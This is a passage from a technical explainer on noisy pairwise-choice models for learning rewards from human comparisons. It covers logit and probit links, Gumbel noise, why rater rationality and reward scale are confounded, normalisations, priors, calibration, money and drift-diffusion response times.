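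This result shows that the students weren't choosing at random, but it doesn't show that their mistakes depended on how close the wagers were. A student with a fixed ranking of the wagers who gave the wrong answer 12% of the time, regardless of how close they were, would answer in a cycle 10.6% of the time. The real students did so 10.4% and 10.7% of the time. Comparing different sets of wagers gives better evidence that closeness mattered. In sets where every pair of wagers differed by at most half a cent in average payout, 20.3% of the answers formed cycles, compared with 9.3% in the remaining sets.

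### How Gumbel noise produces the logistic curve

The second assumption supplies a complete link function, and one way to justify the logistic function is to model the source of the rater's mistakes. Suppose the rater perceives each return with a random error, as G₁ + ε₁ and G₂ + ε₂, and chooses whichever looks larger. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model like this in 1927, with normally distributed errors. Economists call such models random utility models. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) describes several attempts in the 1950s to model consumers' choices probabilistically, before Daniel McFadden developed the logistic version that economists adopted in the 1970s.

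The logistic function results if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). The proof in Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, uses the fact that a Gumbel error equals −log Y, where Y is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and an average of 1. The rater chooses trajectory 1 when

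G₁ − log Y₁ > G₂ − log Y₂

which is the same as

Y₁/v₁ < Y₂/v₂, where v₁ = e^G₁ and v₂ = e^G₂

This is a race between two alarm clocks, in which clock 1 rings at a rate of v₁ and clock 2 at a rate of v₂. The probability density for clock 1 ringing at time t is v₁e^(−v₁t), and the probability that clock 2 hasn't rung by then is e^(−v₂t). Multiplying these and adding up over all possible times gives

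P(1 over 2) = ∫₀^∞ v₁e^(−v₁t) e^(−v₂t) dt = v₁/(v₁ + v₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the "worths" from Bradley and Terry's original version. B has a worth of 2.72 and C has a worth of 1, so the rater chooses B with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%.

Multiplying both errors by T gives other values of β. The rater now chooses trajectory 1 when G₁ + Tε₁ > G₂ + Tε₂. Dividing both sides by T restores the original errors but turns the returns into G₁/T and G₂/T, so the probability becomes σ((G₁ − G₂)/T). The temperature T therefore measures how widely the errors spread. The original Gumbel errors have a variance of π²/6, or a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the scaled errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28T.

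Setting β = 1 defines the unit of reward by the rater's noise, without reference to anything in the task itself. A return difference of 1 then equals about 0.78 standard deviations of the error in one perceived return.

Only noise that differs between the two trajectories affects the choice. If a rater in a good mood overrates both by the same amount, the choice doesn't change. Yellott shows this for normal errors with a common correlation. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.75 produce the same choices as independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. So a rater's scores for single trajectories could vary a lot from day to day while their comparisons remained quite consistent.

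A modeller can use the logistic function without assuming Gumbel errors. Yellott proves that some other error distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, and that only choices among three or more options single out the Gumbel. He also gives a condition that would justify assuming it. Suppose someone chooses among coffee, tea and milk, with the same number of identical cups of each. If the chance of choosing coffee doesn't depend on that number, then independent errors must be Gumbel.

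### Logit and probit

Economists call the model with the logistic function a logit model and the one with normal errors a probit model. In a probit model, the modeller usually sets the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors to 1. The same choice probabilities then imply smaller differences in return:

| Comparison | Probability | Difference under logit | Difference under probit | Ratio |
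|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 73.1% | 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| A over B | 88.1% | 2 | 1.18 | 1.70 |
| A over C | 95.3% | 3 | 1.67 | 1.80 |

Estimating the reward for a cup from the choices between B and C gives 2 with a logit model and 1.23 with a probit model. The estimates differ mostly because the two models use different conventions for the spread of the noise. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, in the logit model and 1 in the probit model. Multiplying the probit differences by 1.81 gives 1.12, 2.14 and 3.03, which are close to the logit values.

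The remaining disagreement reflects the shapes of the curves. The probit differences of 0.62 and 1.18 add up to 1.80, not 1.67. A probit model that matched the first two probabilities would therefore predict that the rater chooses A over C 96.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% under logit. Telling these predictions apart would take a lot of data, because even 1,000 comparisons of A with C would leave a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Yellott reports that both models, and a third with a different curve, fitted a large collection of comparison data very well.

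The choice of curve has little effect on the spacing in this example. If the modeller uses the comparisons of A with B and B with C, B is 33% of the way from C to A under logit and 34% under probit. The curves differ more for very lopsided comparisons. For a probability of 99.9%, the reward difference under logit is 2.2 times the difference under probit.

In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) argue that researchers often choose a logit or probit model for convenience and then draw conclusions that depend on that model. They propose keeping only the premise that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it. They call the resulting models distribution-free Fechnerian models, after the 19th-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner.

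Their example has three options: a 10% chance of 100 dollars, a 50% chance of 40 dollars, and 25 dollars for certain. The parameter r is positive for people who avoid risk and negative for people who seek it. Suppose a person's probability of choosing the certain 25 dollars over the 10% gamble is highest, that of choosing the 50% gamble over the 10% gamble is lower, and that of choosing the 25 dollars over the 50% gamble is lowest. If strength of preference is the difference in utility, that order fits any r between −0.465 and 1.017, so it doesn't show whether the person seeks or avoids risk. With enough data, a probit model could estimate r very precisely, but the extra precision would depend on the normal curve being correct.

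### When mistakes don't track differences in value

The first assumption can fail too. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C, but errs 10% of the time however much the options differ. The rater then chooses A over B as often as A over C. Under Davidson and Marschak's definition, the difference in utility between A and B would have to equal the difference between A and C. That would make B and C equally good, which contradicts the rater's preference for B, so no utility function fits. Ryan also considers a weaker kind of model, in which the probability of choosing the better option never falls as the difference in utility grows, but doesn't have to rise. This rater fits that model with any utilities that put the options in the right order. The first assumption therefore gives information about the spacing of utilities only if even a small increase in the difference makes the better option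 more likely to be chosen.

A related problem arises when people never make mistakes. Someone will always take 6 cents over 5 cents, and 5,000 dollars over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition makes the two differences in utility equal. Davidson and Marschak call this "intuitively absurd" and quote an old adage from the study of sensation, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". They suggest exempting such pairs from the definition, but they didn't rework the theorem to do so.

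Adding intermediate amounts of money wouldn't create a chain of uncertain choices from 5 cents to 5,000 dollars, because people always take the larger amount. The wagers in the experiment avoided this problem because the students had to weigh an improvement in the best outcome against a decline in the worst one. Trajectories can have the same problem as money. A contains everything in D plus another cup, so it's hard to see why an attentive rater would choose D 27% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 predicts.

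An experiment described in *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, suggests that mistakes depend on how hard two options are to compare, as well as on how far apart they are in value. Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. The inmates picked a slightly larger rectangle over one of a similar shape 85% of the time, but over one of a different shape only 67% of the time. The two smaller rectangles had the same area, and when the inmates compared them with each other, they picked each one half the time. A model in which only the difference in perceived area matters would predict that the inmates picked the larger rectangle equally often over either smaller one. A logit model fitted to each comparison separately would estimate the difference to be about 2.4 times as large for the similar shape as for the different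 one.

The same pattern occurs in choices between lotteries and in the mating choices of female túngara frogs. It could easily occur in trajectory comparisons too. Two clips that are identical until the robot drops a cup in one of them are easy to compare, but a slow, careful robot and a fast, clumsy one are not. If the true difference in return were the same in both pairs, raters would probably agree more about the dropped cup, and a Bradley–Terry model would wrongly assign that pair a larger difference in return.

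He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this by dividing the difference in utility by a distance between the two options:

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j))/d(i, j))

F is an increasing function and d measures how different the options are. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two options can't exceed the distance through a third. This is the moderate utility model. The ordinary difference model is the special case where all distances are equal.

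Allowing for distance makes the predictions much looser. Suppose a rater chooses X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. The models differ in how often they require the rater to choose X over Z:

| Model | X over Z |
|---|---|
| Moderate utility | More than 60% |
| Probability rises with the utility difference | More than 80% |
| Probit | 86.3% |
| Logit | 85.7% |

He and Natenzon prove that, for a finite set of options, the condition in the first row is the model's only testable implication. Many different utilities and distances fit the same choices. The choices identify the order of the utilities, and sometimes that one pair of options is closer together than another. Doubling every utility and every distance leaves all the probabilities the same. In effect, each pair has its own temperature, and the modeller needs another source for the distances before the probabilities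 can determine the spacing of the utilities.

Rejecting a model of noisy choice doesn't always show which part of it is wrong. A rater with β = 1 might choose between two coin flips, one giving A or C and the other giving B or C. A's return is 2 higher than B's, so the expected returns differ by 1 and the rater should choose the first flip 73% of the time. Replacing C with another trajectory in both flips shouldn't change that. Ryan reports that experiments by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden firmly rejected predictions of this kind. Either people don't judge lotteries by expected utility, or their mistakes don't depend only on the difference in expected utility, or both. Ryan splits the prediction into two weaker conditions so that researchers can test these explanations separately.

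### Whether the differences measure strength of preference

Even if the probabilities satisfy Davidson and Marschak's conditions, it is disputable whether the resulting differences show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) distinguish absolutely cardinal utility, which is unique up to a positive linear transformation without further conditions, from relatively cardinal utility, which is unique in this sense only once someone has decided what form the representation should take.

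Davidson and Marschak's utility is only relatively cardinal, because their definition stipulates that probabilities depend on differences. Replacing u with v = e^u gives an equally accurate description in terms of ratios:

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) if and only if v(a)/v(b) ≥ v(c)/v(d)

Exponentiating the returns of A, B and C changes them from 3, 1 and 0 to 20.1, 2.7 and 1. B is a third of the way from C to A on the original scale but only 9% of the way on the exponential scale. Bradley and Terry used the exponential scale for their worths, and both scales predict the same choices.

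Actions can rank differently on the two scales when the outcome is uncertain. For example, a lottery that gives A a quarter of the time and C otherwise has an expected return of 0.75, less than B's return of 1, but an average worth of 5.8, more than B's 2.7. Maximising expected return, as reinforcement learning does, assumes that return is the right scale, and choices between trajectories that are certain to occur can't justify that assumption.

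Davidson and Marschak deal with this by also requiring that a person choose a over an even chance of a or b as often as they choose that gamble over b. The utility of an even gamble is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes. A stronger version of this requirement implies that P(a, b) > P(c, d) if and only if the person usually chooses an even chance of a or d over an even chance of b or c. The spacing of utilities inferred from mistakes must then match the spacing inferred from gambles, and an experiment can check whether it does.

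Baccelli and Mongin think utility can represent strength of preference even if it is only relatively cardinal. They object to using choice probabilities for this because the axioms are only about how often people choose things, so nothing in the theorem makes utility differences represent strength of preference. They also cite an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a boy hesitates between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and between the pony and a slightly better bicycle, but immediately picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If probabilities measured strength of preference, two small differences would have to add up to a large one. Finally, they find it strange to attribute a precise ordering of preference differences to people whose choices are so unstable that they may not have an ordinary preference ordering at all.

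They prefer questions about exchanges, such as whether someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer would rather swap the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The answer is still a choice, but it directly compares two improvements.

Cavagnaro and Regenwetter instead take strength of preference as the basic concept and assume that it determines the order of the choice probabilities. The probabilities then have the meaning that Baccelli and Mongin say is missing, but only because it is assumed. The framework also allows strength of preference to be something other than a difference in utility. It can accommodate the rater who always errs 10% of the time by treating all of that rater's preferences as equally strong. Savage's example therefore challenges measuring strength by differences in utility, but not necessarily the idea that people choose more consistently when their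 preferences are stronger.

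## Why reward magnitude and rater rationality are confounded

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and a modeller has unlimited answers about every pair of trajectories. The log-odds for a pair then equal β times the difference in return. High log-odds could mean that one trajectory is much better than the other, or that the rater seldom slips. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, and dividing β by c cancels the change:

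σ((β/c)(cG₁ − cG₂)) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂))

The pairs (R, β) and (cR, β/c) give every comparison the same probability for any c > 0, because the probabilities depend only on the product βR. The choices can therefore identify at most this product, not R and β separately.

The confound doesn't depend on the logistic curve, since the same cancellation happens in a probit model. It also happens in Christiano and colleagues' version, where raters answer at random 10% of the time. Offering three or more trajectories doesn't help, because Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on β times each return. Lotteries don't help either if the rater makes Boltzmann choices between them, because multiplying rewards by c also multiplies expected returns by c.

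### Two raters and one pair

Imagine two raters who compare trajectory A, where the robot delivers two cups, with trajectory C, where it delivers none. Over many repetitions, the first rater chooses A 95% of the time and the second chooses it 75% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 and 1.10. A's return is 1.5 times the reward for a cup, so β times that reward is 1.96 for the first rater and 0.73 for the second. Here are three of the many possible explanations:

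| Explanation | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| The first rater cares more about cups | Reward 1.96, β = 1 | Reward 0.73, β = 1 |
| The first rater is more careful | Reward 2, β = 0.98 | Reward 2, β = 0.37 |
| The second rater cares more but is far less careful | Reward 1, β = 1.96 | Reward 10, β = 0.07 |

Comparisons involving B, where the robot delivers one cup late, cannot distinguish the three explanations. All three predict that the first rater chooses B over C 73% of the time and the second does so 59% of the time. Their predictions also match for A over B (88% and 68%) and for every other pair. Any given set of answers is therefore equally probable under all three explanations, so no number of comparisons can provide evidence for one over another.

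The modeller may have seen the second rater looking at a phone, but that evidence does not come from the choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, whose values the modeller already knows.

The same problem arises in psychiatry, where some people with depression make more variable choices in experiments with rewards. They might value the rewards less, perhaps because they take less pleasure in things, or they might value them as much as anyone else but choose more noisily. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, a review of this research, points out that in the usual choice formula a rise in value can cancel a rise in temperature.

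Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale parameter such as β can exist even though the data don't identify it, and that this matters most when someone applies the model. Suppose a modeller sets β to 1 and fits rewards to the answers of raters who had plenty of time. If the same raters then have to hurry, their true β will probably fall while their tastes stay the same. The fitted rewards are already scaled by the old β, so the model will predict more consistent answers than the hurried raters give.

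### Full trajectories when β is unknown

With a known β, Bradley–Terry comparisons of full trajectories determine every difference in return. To see what is left when β is unknown, suppose that (R, β) and (R′, β′) give the same probabilities for every pair. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the log-odds must match too:

β′(G′₁ − G′₂) = β(G₁ − G₂)

Now let trajectory 2 be a fixed reference trajectory and let trajectory 1 be any other. Rearranging gives

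G′₁ = (β/β′)G₁ + k

where k is the same for every trajectory. The two reward functions therefore have returns that differ by a positive multiple and an added constant. The converse also holds, because any reward function with such returns gives the same probabilities once β has been adjusted to match.

This is the same ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues find in Theorem 3.12 for noiseless choices between lotteries. A noisy rater's choices determine one thing that those lottery choices don't, the scale of the rewards, but only if β is known.

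Comparisons between fragments determine their returns except for scale, because comparisons with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, rule out an added constant. If a rater chooses one cup over nothing 88% of the time and two cups over nothing 98% of the time, the return for two cups is about twice the return for one. The returns could be 2 and 4, or 20 and 40 with a rationality coefficient one-tenth as large.

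### What the choices still determine

Comparisons can still identify quantities that don't change when every reward is multiplied by c, such as the ranking of trajectories and the ratios of return differences. For both raters above, the log-odds of preferring A to C are three times those of preferring B to C, so A's return exceeds C's by three times as much as B's does, however careful each rater was.

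Comparisons can also identify the ratios of feature weights, for the same reason. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a fitted logistic regression estimates β times each weight, and dividing one coefficient by another removes β. Economists use this to calculate willingness to pay. Suppose each extra minute of travel lowers the log-odds of choosing a train by 0.06, and each extra dollar lowers them by 0.3. Then travellers will pay 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 dollars to save a minute, however consistent their choices are.

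Rescaling every reward also leaves the policies with the highest expected return unchanged, just as it left the better action unchanged in Knox and colleagues' gamble. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity about the reward function tolerable for a task if every reward function still possible leads to the same result. An unknown scale is therefore tolerable for finding an optimal policy, but generally not for tasks that combine the reward with something measured in other units, such as training a language model with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy.

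### How econometricians ran into the problem

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* that coefficients from two data sets can differ even when only the error variance differs. Econometricians call β the "scale", and it falls as the error variance rises.

Suppose a second survey of the train travellers has confusing questions that double the standard deviation of their errors. The time coefficient shrinks from −0.06 to −0.03 and the cost coefficient from −0.3 to −0.15. Both groups would still pay 20 cents to save a minute, but an analyst who compared the coefficients one at a time would conclude that the second group cares half as much about time and money.

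Swait and Louviere proposed a two-step test. The analyst first checks whether the coefficients in one data set could be a constant multiple of those in the other and, if so, whether that multiple is 1. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* applies the test to four data sets on how people choose between modes of transport. The data sets differed in whether the options had descriptive labels when the researchers designed the questions, and whether they had them when the researchers presented the questions. The first step did not reject proportional coefficients, but forcing the four scales to be equal made the fit significantly worse, with a test statistic above 12 against a critical value of 7.8. The researchers concluded that labelling had affected the scale but not the coefficients.

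The test doesn't quite support that conclusion. People who cared one and a half times as much about time, cost and everything else in the model would also produce coefficients that were a constant multiple of the others. It's more plausible that labels change how consistently people answer than how much they care about everything, but we can't tell from the choices alone.

Marketers have a similar problem when they compare groups of customers. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* notes that a coefficient may be large because people like a product more or because they choose more decisively. To study the second effect alone, the researchers had one person choose the redder-looking box in thousands of pairs. The choices roughly followed a logistic curve. The size of the coefficient could only reflect how well this person told the colours apart,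 because a computer had set the amount of red in each box, whereas nobody has a comparable measurement of a trajectory's return.

Some economists have tried to separate the two effects statistically by letting scale vary at random from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* fits such models to ten data sets. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this method can't separate the effects. They attribute any improvement in fit to more flexible assumptions about how the products of scale and coefficients vary across people.

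### Choosing a normalisation

Since many reward functions fit equally well, modellers usually adopt a convention that picks one. Suppose a robot delivers cups and plates, and unlimited answers show that an extra cup adds 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing a clip and an extra plate adds 0.4. Four common conventions give different results:

| Normalisation | Reward for a cup | Reward for a plate | β |
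|---|---|---|---|
| β is 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The reward for a cup is 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.3 |
| The weights have length 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The weights sum to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.7 |

The length of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, so weights of 0.6 and 0.8 have length √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. In every row, a plate is worth a third more than a cup, and multiplying the rewards by β gives 0.3 and 0.4. Hess and Rose argue that saying a model sets scale to 1, as in the first row, is just another way of saying that only the product of β and the rewards is estimated.

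A normalisation does no harm as long as nobody treats it as a finding. For the two raters who compared A with C, setting β = 1 gives rewards for a cup of 1.96 and 0.73, so the first rater appears to care more about cups. If the reward for a cup is set to 1 instead, the same two numbers become the values of β, and the first rater appears more careful.

Adding a feature the rater cares about can also change the estimate of β, even if the rater is no more careful. Suppose new clips include napkins, which never appeared before, and an extra napkin adds 1.2 to the log-odds. The coefficients for cups and plates are still 0.3 and 0.4, but the vector of all three coefficients has length 1.3, so under the unit-length convention β rises from 0.5 to 1.3.

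### Estimating rewards and rationality together

Several recent papers estimate both reward magnitude and rationality from choices. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to recover the payoffs and the temperature from players' moves in two-player zero-sum games. Each player makes Boltzmann choices in response to the other's typical behaviour. Virk and colleagues describe the confounding as being unable to tell a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one.

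Their solution is to assume that the payoff weights have a known length, C. The algorithm first uses least squares to estimate the weights divided by the temperature, which the moves do identify. It then chooses the temperature that gives the weights length C. If the estimated ratios have length 0.5 and C is 1, the temperature must be 2.

By Theorem 4.4, this works exactly when the observed behaviour provides enough independent equations to determine the direction of the weights and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. Uniform choices could come from players with nothing at stake or from players who ignore the stakes, and no finite temperature makes weights of length 1 produce them.

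In simulations with a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observed moves, the algorithm estimated the weights with an average error of 0.12. An existing method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct temperature, 0.50 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when given a temperature of 4. Virk and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is needed when the temperature is unknown.

But the large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true weights had length 1, so halving the assumed temperature halves the estimated weights and produces an error of 0.5 even with perfect data, while doubling it produces an error of 1. The new algorithm avoided these errors because it was given the correct length. If it had assumed a length of 0.5, it would have made the same error as the existing method with a temperature of 1. In another simulation, Virk and colleagues vary the assumed length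 from a tenth of the true one to ten times as much. The estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the direction of the weights remains accurate.

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to personalise a language model. They start with a set of models, each trained to do well on one measure, such as the coherence of a story or the quality of its dialogue. They infer how much weight a user gives each measure from the user's choices between outputs, then average the models in those proportions. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. Shen and colleagues show that if the sum weren't fixed, multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. The choices alone identify only the ratio of each weight to the temperature, but because the weights sum to 1, the temperature is 1 divided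 by the sum of these ratios.

The resulting temperature also depends on how they rescale the scores, even for the same user. They divide the differences in score between two outputs by the largest of those differences, so the weighted total always lies between −1 and 1. With a temperature of 1, no choice probability could then exceed 73%, and a user who is more consistent than that needs a lower temperature.

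None of this is a problem for their purpose, because averaging models requires only proportions. With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the personalised models beat an equal-weight average in 92% of decided contests on summaries of radiology reports, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) estimates a reward for each item and a β for each crowdworker. After each round of fitting, it shifts the rewards to average zero, rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1, and adjusts every worker's β to compensate. The model also allows a negative β for workers who deliberately give wrong answers. This adds another ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

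The method was tested on about 250,000 judgments of which of two people looked older. The method put 79.2% of pairs in the right order by actual age, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't change either figure, so the test couldn't show whether the rewards had the right magnitude.

### How a prior splits the product

A Bayesian modeller can instead treat reward magnitude and rater rationality as unknown and give each a prior, a probability distribution over its plausible values before any answers are collected. This produces estimates of both without an explicit normalisation, but the answers determine only the product of the two, and how that product is split between them depends on the priors.

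Let w be the reward for a cup, and suppose that unlimited answers show a rater choosing B over C 88% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and B's return is 0.5w, so βw = 4. The answers rule out every combination of β and w with a different product. Among the combinations that remain, they favour none, so each keeps the relative plausibility that the prior gave it:

p(β | βw, answers) = p(β | βw)

Suppose the priors for w and β are independent, each with a median of 1, and the logarithm of each is normally distributed. The posterior medians then depend on how uncertain the modeller was about each quantity at the start:

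| Prior variance of log w | Prior variance of log β | Posterior median of w | Posterior median of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The estimate of whichever quantity has the wider prior shifts more to match the product. In the last row, the modeller fixes β at 1, the usual normalisation. In the first row, the median of w has doubled from 1 to 2, and a reader could easily mistake this for a discovery about how much the rater values cups. The 95% interval for w still runs from 0.5 to 8, and more answers won't narrow it.

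Shen and colleagues prove the same kind of result for the weights in their model. If two measures always rise and fall together in the outputs a user compares, the user's choices can determine their combined weight but not how to divide it between them. Conditional on what the choices determine, the posterior for the rest is the same as the prior.

Penalties on large parameters have a similar effect. If βw = 4, then w² + β² is smallest when w and β both equal 2. Penalising w² sixteen times as heavily moves the minimum to w = 1 and β = 4, with no change in fit. Shejole and colleagues use a mild penalty on rewards and a Gaussian prior on workers' β values, partly to prevent what they call degenerate scaling, but they fix the unit by explicit rescaling.

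*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines comparisons with ratings to find the best items in a set. It explicitly fixes the scale of the items' quality by choosing the standard deviation of quality in the prior. Doubling both that standard deviation and the spread of the evaluators' errors would not change the probability of their answers.

With few comparisons, the prior can also dominate the estimate of the product of reward magnitude and rationality. In simulations with only 10 comparisons, Shen and colleagues' 90% intervals for the weights divided by the temperature contained the true value 89% of the time. Intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and reliable, since the simulated users came from that prior. More comparisons would gradually reduce the prior's influence on the product, but not on how that product is split between magnitude and rationality.

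## What evidence can separate magnitude from rationality

More comparisons of the same kind can't separate β from the rewards. The modeller needs evidence that connects the rater's choices to something with its own scale, such as points in a game, dollars, seconds, or the words "much better". Each of these can supply a unit for the reward, but only under an assumption about the rater.

### Judging by a known reward

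The most direct approach is calibration, in which the rater first judges trajectories by a reward function that the researcher has made up. Suppose the researcher tells the rater to count each delivered cup as 2 points, with the second step counting half. Trajectories A, B and C then have returns of 3, 1 and 0 points, so the researcher knows every difference in return. Over many repetitions, the rater picks A over C 82% of the time. The log-odds are about 1.5, so

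β = log-odds / difference in return = 1.5/3 = 0.5 per point

The other pairs provide a check. With β at 0.5, the rater should pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 62% of the time. If the real rates are very different from these, no single β describes this rater.

The researcher then asks the same rater to judge the clips by personal taste, and the rater picks A over C 95% of the time. Dividing the log-odds of 2.94 by the β of 0.5 gives a difference in return of 5.9. A's return is 1.5 times the reward for a cup, so a cup is worth about 3.9 points to this rater. A modeller who had set β to 1 would have got 1.96.

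Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues have run calibration experiments, but applying a β estimated from a told reward to the rater's own preferences always assumes that the rater is equally noisy about both. If this rater's β were 1 for personal taste, a cup would be worth 1.96 points, and the choices would be exactly the same. There is good reason to expect β to differ between the two tasks, because applying a told reward is mostly counting and arithmetic. An attentive rater with a calculator might never get it wrong, and the estimate of β would then have no finite value, even if the same rater wavered over which clip looked better.

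The value of a point can also vary between people. In some psychology experiments, people learn by trial and error which option gives the most points, and modellers usually assume that everyone values 100 points at exactly 100. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) point out in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* that this assumption may not hold, and that the choices can't separate the value of a point from β. Calibration therefore measures how sharply a rater responds to each point, which depends on how careful the rater is and how much the points matter to them.

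### Money as an outside unit

Money can supply a unit without a separate calibration task. Suppose each clip also shows what the delivery cost the rater. A logistic regression finds that an extra cup adds 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing a clip and an extra dollar of cost subtracts 0.15. As with the train travellers, β cancels when one coefficient is divided by the other:

willingness to pay for a cup = 0.3/0.15 = 2 dollars

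Setting the value of a dollar to 1 gives a reward of 2 for a cup and a β of 0.15 per dollar. This is mathematically another normalisation, but dollars also measure things outside the comparisons, so the modeller can work out whether an extra cup is worth the electricity the robot uses. The calculation assumes that the rater treats the price as real money and values the twentieth dollar as much as the first.

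Researchers can also ask for an amount directly. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum had five labelers state how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for over 25,000 pairs of responses. They then fitted a reward function by least squares, so that differences in reward matched the stated amounts as closely as possible. This method doesn't involve β, because it doesn't infer the strength of a preference from mistakes. The value for replacing a response that consisted only of the error message "#NAME?" was 6.34, while the value for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was 0.13. The amounts were hypothetical, and stating one took the labelers roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a response.

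Whitfill and Slocum also tested how well rewards learned from choices could predict the stated amounts. On held-out pairs, their mean squared error was higher than that of rewards learned from the amounts, which had an error 56% lower. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the Bradley–Terry model captures strength of preference poorly. That may be right, but mean squared error depends on the units, and choices alone don't put rewards in dollars, so part of the gap could be a mismatch of scale.

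Willingness to pay doesn't show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's. If a student would pay 2 dollars for an extra cup and a millionaire would pay 20, the millionaire might care more about cups or less about dollars. Multiplying all of the millionaire's rewards by a positive constant, including the value of a dollar, wouldn't change how much the millionaire would pay.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts before pooling them. Because the divisor differs between labelers, this changes how much each labeler counts in the average. It also gives up the dollar as a common unit and treats the labelers' preferences as equally strong overall. Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by saying that multiplying a reward function by a constant makes no difference, which is true of one labeler's reward function but not of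 an average in which each labeler's amounts are multiplied by a different constant.

### How the drift-diffusion model uses response times

A rater who takes a long time to choose might be cautious, or might find the two clips almost equally good. Psychologists distinguish these explanations with the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice as a running tally of evidence:

1. The tally starts at zero, favouring neither trajectory.
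2. It moves towards the better trajectory at an average rate v, called the drift. In preference learning, the drift is the difference in return, so a stronger preference moves the tally faster.
3. Random noise also pushes the tally up and down.
4. The rater chooses trajectory 1 when the tally reaches b, or trajectory 2 when it reaches −b. The distance b, called the boundary, represents caution. A rater with a more distant boundary waits for more evidence, which takes longer but leads to fewer mistakes.

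The recorded response time also includes what *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* calls non-decision time, such as the time it takes to prepare and make the response.

Suppose the noise alone would give the tally a standard deviation of 1 after one second. If p is the probability of choosing trajectory 1, then

log-odds = 2bv

average decision time = (b/v) × (p − (1 − p))

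The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b, so choices alone reveal only the product of caution and strength of preference. The second supplies their ratio, because dividing p − (1 − p) by the average time gives v/b. Multiplying the two results isolates the drift:

(log-odds/2) × (p − (1 − p))/(average time) = bv × v/b = v²

Here are two raters who make the same choices for different reasons:

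| | Decisive rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (difference in return) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Boundary | 1 | 2 |
| β | 2 | 4 |
| Chooses the better trajectory | 88% | 88% |
| Average decision time | 0.76 seconds | 3.05 seconds |

For the cautious rater, half the log-odds is 1 and p − (1 − p) is 0.76. Dividing 0.76 by 3.05 gives 0.25, and the drift is the square root of that, 0.5. The boundary must then be 2. A modeller who saw only the choices would have inferred the same rewards for both raters.

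But these calculations assume that both raters have the same amount of noise in their tallies. If the noise has a standard deviation of η after one second, the log-odds become 2bv/η², while the formula for the average time stays the same. Doubling v, b and η therefore changes neither the choice probabilities nor the response times. A distracted rater with a drift of 2, a boundary of 2 and noise of 2 would choose the better trajectory 88% of the time and take 0.76 seconds on average, the same as the decisive rater, even though the distracted rater's preference is twice as strong.

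So response times can separate strong preferences from caution, but not from low noise in the decision process. Setting η to 1 makes the noise the unit of measurement for returns. A difference in return of 1 then means that the evidence moves on average by one standard deviation of the noise in one second. Van Maanen and Miletić show that several other models of choice also need a fixed parameter, as the diffusion model does.

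### What response-time methods have achieved

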